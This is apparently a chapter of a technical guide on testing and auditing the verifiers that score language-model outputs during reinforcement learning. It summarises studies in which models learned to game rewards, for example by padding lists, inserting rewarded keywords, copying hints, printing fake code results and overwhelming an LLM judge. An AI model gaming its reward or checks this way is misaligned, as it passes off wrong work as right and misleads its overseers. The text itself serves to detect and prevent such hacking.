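A fixed set of tricks tests the reward only against exploits the designer has thought of. Fuzzing can find others by automatically altering wrong outputs, keeping the ones that score well, and altering those again.

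Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested this on verifiers with deliberate flaws. The mathematics verifier accepted the first number in a response as the answer. The tool-call verifier checked only that the required keys were present, and the program verifier accepted printed text in place of a returned result.

Ray drew outputs from a fixed pool and used only the verifier's score as feedback. Two tries were enough to find a wrong output that earned the reward in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. Random picking would do about as well on tool calls, since the flawed verifier accepted 87% of the wrong ones.

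In a second, more informative experiment, a simple learner adjusted how often it chose each output according to the reward. On tool calls, its reward reached 1.00, but a stricter verifier accepted only 18% of its choices. When the stricter verifier supplied the reward, the learner reached 92% by both measures.

An exploit that the untrained model almost never produces is still worth addressing, because training can make it common. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a secret reward for using one particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of outputs before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, took longer, reaching 47.7% by step 100, when the run ended.

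### Changing right outputs slightly

Another test is to edit a gold answer and check how the reward changes. Edits that keep the meaning, such as reordering the keys of a record, shouldn't change the reward. Edits that make the answer wrong, such as replacing "Paktia" with "Paktika", should lower it by the amount the designer intended. Nobody has to label the edited answers, because the type of edit determines whether each one is still correct.

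Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 answers to mathematics problems and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the edits that kept the meaning. For the default configuration of math-verify, a popular checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one.

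The edits that changed the meaning exposed a different flaw. One verifier allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which equals 1 when the gold answer is 10,000. It therefore rejected all whole numbers that were off by one when the gold answer was below 10,000, and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Its average false positive rate of 16% on these edits would not have revealed this threshold by itself.

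The same verifier returned no verdict on 12.7% of the edits that kept the meaning, because it couldn't parse them. Xin counts these failures separately, since a crash on a wrong answer doesn't show that the verifier can recognize the error.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to τ-bench's scoring code without calling any model. A recorded run that had passed scored 1, and its score correctly fell to 0 after one database entry was corrupted. But an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, so a reward can detect a corrupted output and still give credit for an empty one.

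GRPO depends on which outputs score higher than others, so the designer should also check that the reward ranks them correctly. Before their training runs, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, partial and padded ones. They calculated each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting one half. The table compares selection error with the true score after training. The true score was 0.731 before training.

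| Verifier | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Cannot distinguish some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores padding | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The last verifier ranked explanations no better than chance but did less damage than some others, because it gave the model little to learn from. In the original experiments, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as ones that underrated them, given the same selection error and the same share of steps with a training signal. A replication found effects in the same direction but of different sizes, so the audit can rank verifiers by risk but can't predict the size of the loss.

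### Comparing the verifier with a stricter one

Running a loose verifier and a strict one on the same outputs saves reading time, because the designer can start with the outputs that only the loose one accepts. Ray did this with 500 wrong tool calls and added one check at a time.

| Latest check added | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
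| Argument values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate keys | 62 |
| Output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

Checking the argument values removed the most errors, but the size of each drop probably reflects how Ray built the test. The test had eight kinds of wrong tool call, and every drop is close to a multiple of 62.5, an eighth of 500. The table therefore shows which kinds of error each check stops, but not how often a model in training would make them.

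The 500 cases also included no correct tool calls, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0. A designer who copies this test should add many correct outputs in unusual but acceptable forms.

Ray's mathematics cases did include right answers. The loosest verifier accepted 100 of the 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers left it at 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance brought it to zero. A check that catches nothing new may not be worth keeping if it could reject right answers.

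To see whether existing software had similar flaws, Ray ran 100 of the mathematics cases through math-verify and through a stricter checker based on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics.

| | math-verify | SymPy-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Outputs it could parse, of 100 | 90 | 76 |

All ten of math-verify's false positives were responses that mentioned the gold value in prose without marking it as the final answer. These responses count as wrong only because Ray's rules require a marker.

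The stricter checker could parse 14 fewer outputs. Ray warns that a verifier can reduce false positives just by accepting fewer formats, which may penalize right answers. Here, both checkers accepted all 40 right answers. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it also failed to parse any of them, so that result doesn't show how well it can judge a call.

These tests are limited because the tasks were artificial, Ray planted the flaws, and no language model was trained. The strict verifier also only approximates the truth, so any error that both verifiers accept goes undetected. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes an exploit that hand-written cases could easily have missed. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to accept wrong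 answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

### Signals to watch during training

Output length is the usual warning sign, but a model can pad a list even as its output gets shorter. In one run that Arunkumar and colleagues did with the verifier that ignored padding, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 while the explanations shrank from 68 words to 58. Tracking the number of items per list would have revealed the problem.

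Precision and recall should also have separate plots. A model trained on that verifier cited nearly every feature when tested on real access-control policies. Its recall was 0.965. Its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of any model tested, but its F1 of 0.779 was the highest. Many features mattered in those policies, so citing nearly every feature did little to lower its F1.

The most useful plot compares the reward with a stricter score that is not used in training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a run on programming tasks in which the share of solutions that passed the tests stayed high while the share that passed without a shortcut fell. To prevent this, the researchers regularly sampled outputs, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off a monitor. They added recurring tricks to the monitor, which penalized those tricks in the next round. Because the monitor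 then affects the reward, it is no longer an independent measure, and the designer needs another score that stays out of the reward.

A sudden jump is a reason to read the outputs immediately, as in the HotpotQA run where the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply. In Prime Intellect's experiments with the secret word "silver", the share of outputs using the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. Its variation within groups peaked within two steps of that point, partly because a yes-or-no feature varies most when half of the outputs have it. An alarm set for the peak would come late, so it is better to set one for the first steady rise.

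Nobody knows the secret word in a real run, but the designer can log simple features, such as blank fields, repeated values and items per list, and check which ones correlate with higher rewards within groups. This matters most when the model has stopped improving at the real task. When the setting for the real task was changed, the secret word reached half of outputs after 38 steps if the task was nearly impossible, 47 if it was already solved, and 77 if the model could still improve.

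### Measuring the gap between reward and quality

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, offer four measures for comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model from the same family, which was not used in this training, judged the results.

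- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that the judge classes as hacking.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in judged quality, on a scale of 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of outputs that the judge scores lower than the earlier model's.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among only those prompts where the reward went up.

One reward looked only at the form of the answer and favoured refusals. Another also looked for keywords from a reference answer.

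| Model and reward | Hacking rate | Change in quality | Worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, form only | 42.6% | −0.98 | not reported |
| 32 billion, form only | 18.3% | −0.64 | 54.9% |
| 32 billion, with keywords | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

An average isn't enough because, in the last row, quality rose overall but more than a quarter of the outputs got worse. On ambiguous questions, the smallest model's hacking rate under the first reward was 48.1%. In a test on charts, a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

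The fourth measure is easy to apply to incident records. Suppose 40 of 200 outputs (20%) fail a strict check. If the reward rose on 80 of the outputs and 30 of those fail, the newly rewarded failure rate is 37.5%. The gains then went disproportionately to failures, even if the average reward looks good.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several runs and concluded that training created new failures. The measure alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the earlier model's output was already a failure. Their judge may also share biases with the models it judged, and they didn't use human ratings at scale.

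The designer should rerun the earlier tests after any repair to the reward, because a repair can increase hacking. In the same study, adding a reward for mentioning visual evidence, with a keyword check, raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%. In the chart task, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a language model that could see the image checked the evidence.

### Checking a sample of accepted outputs

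All these comparisons need information from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues proved that it's impossible to tell from the training record alone whether a verifier accepts wrong outputs. Even if the designer knows that it does, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to identify those outputs. Such a method also can't be guaranteed to make wrong outputs rarer without making right ones rarer too.

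If the verifier accepts both A and B but only one is right, its record is the same whichever one that is. Discouraging B therefore helps if B is wrong and does harm if B is right. More data from the same verifier can't show which output is right, but an audit can, because someone checks whether an accepted output is correct.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training directly. Let $g$ be the direction in which ordinary training changes the model to raise the acceptance rate, and $h$ the direction that would make the errors found by audits more common. They add the correction

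$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The minus sign pushes the model away from the audited errors. The second term removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, so the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance rises. Accepted outputs are either right or wrong, so whatever probability the correction takes from wrong ones goes to right ones.

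The test used a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right only in those two, so copying the hint passed the check. The model was first trained on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers, so it could already use this exploit.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
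|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted output | not reported | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | not reported | 95.2% |

A quarter of accepted outputs is a lot to check. If 1,000 outputs pass at each step, that means 250 checks per step, which a slower, stronger verifier might manage but people couldn't. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, that the audits cover all the errors the model makes, and that training follows the exact average update. Inaccurate audits weaken the correction.

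A much smaller sample is still enough to estimate the error rate and find flaws to repair. If a person reads 100 random accepted outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Outputs chosen because they look suspicious are better for finding new exploits but can't give an unbiased estimate, so it makes sense to read some of each.

### Random and persistent errors

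The audit should record the number of errors and what they have in common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the model can learn to cause it.

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the output is right. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong outputs with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward for a right output then exceeds that for a wrong one by

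$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right outputs still earn more on average. Random errors therefore mostly slow learning. In one study in the review, a model trained with 40% of questions graded backwards reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But tolerance varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were graded backwards.

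Persistent verifier errors depend on a feature of the output or the prompt. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals using a verifier with such errors built in. When the verifier rejected right answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then caught up. Persistent false positives did more lasting damage.

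| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in one format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the score reached without errors |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the score reached without errors |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

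The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. The model only had to add "Certainly" before its usual working, whereas when it used "python" it wrote imitation code followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes from how common the behaviour is at the start and whether outputs that show it tend to be better or worse than average.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the quality of the final models. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer initially let through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse models. The one-sided error probably pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In both cases, nearly all of the models' wrong answers eventually passed.

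Using a fully accurate verifier every ten steps largely prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it every two steps. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

The scattered MBPP errors and the copied train labels fit this pattern. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

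A verifier's error rate can also rise as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a stronger model's. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak rubric verifier agreed with the reference panel on 76% to 82% of criteria before training, but most of the new credit it gave late in training was wrong. The designer should therefore repeat the audit on outputs from the current model.

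### Testing the reward for incident records

Suppose the first reward for the five-field record gives 0.25 for valid JSON with all five keys and up to 0.15 for each field. A single-value field gets full credit if the gold value appears anywhere in it. The list of groups gets credit in proportion to the share of gold groups it mentions.

The second version gives no credit for form. Each field is worth 0.20 and must match the gold text exactly, and the list earns the smaller of its precision and recall. The third version is the same except that it accepts any spelling from a fixed set and ignores capitalization and stray punctuation.

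The table scores outputs for the Kandahar release, which has a count of 3 and two of the 40 possible groups. We assume the copied release gives the date and count in words and never uses the word "detention".

| Output | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right record | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, with "Kandahar province" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Right except for a count of 13 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
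| Honest attempt: count of 2, Taliban only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Every field blank | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant: no date, Helmand, detention, 1, Taliban | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No date, everything else listed | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Release copied into every field | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The first version fails the degenerate test because listing everything scores higher than the honest attempt. It also fails the editing test because "13" contains "3" and so earns full credit. The second version fixes both problems but rejects "Kandahar province", which the designer would notice by testing correct answers in other forms. The third version accepts "Kandahar province" and keeps both fixes.

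One remaining weakness is that a record with every field blank scores 0.20 on a release that names no groups, because its empty list is correct. This should rarely matter if the untrained model nearly always gets the date right, and the designer can check by counting the prompts on which the blank record outscores the model's output.

During training, the designer can plot the share of records with all five fields correct, the average list length and the number of blank fields. A person can also compare 100 records that earned full reward with the original releases. If four are wrong, the true error rate among full-reward records is probably between 1% and 10%. Unrelated mistakes in the gold answers would need little more than correction. But if all four records came from one press office and had the same wrong province, the model could be learning the error, and the designer should fix the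 gold answers before continuing.
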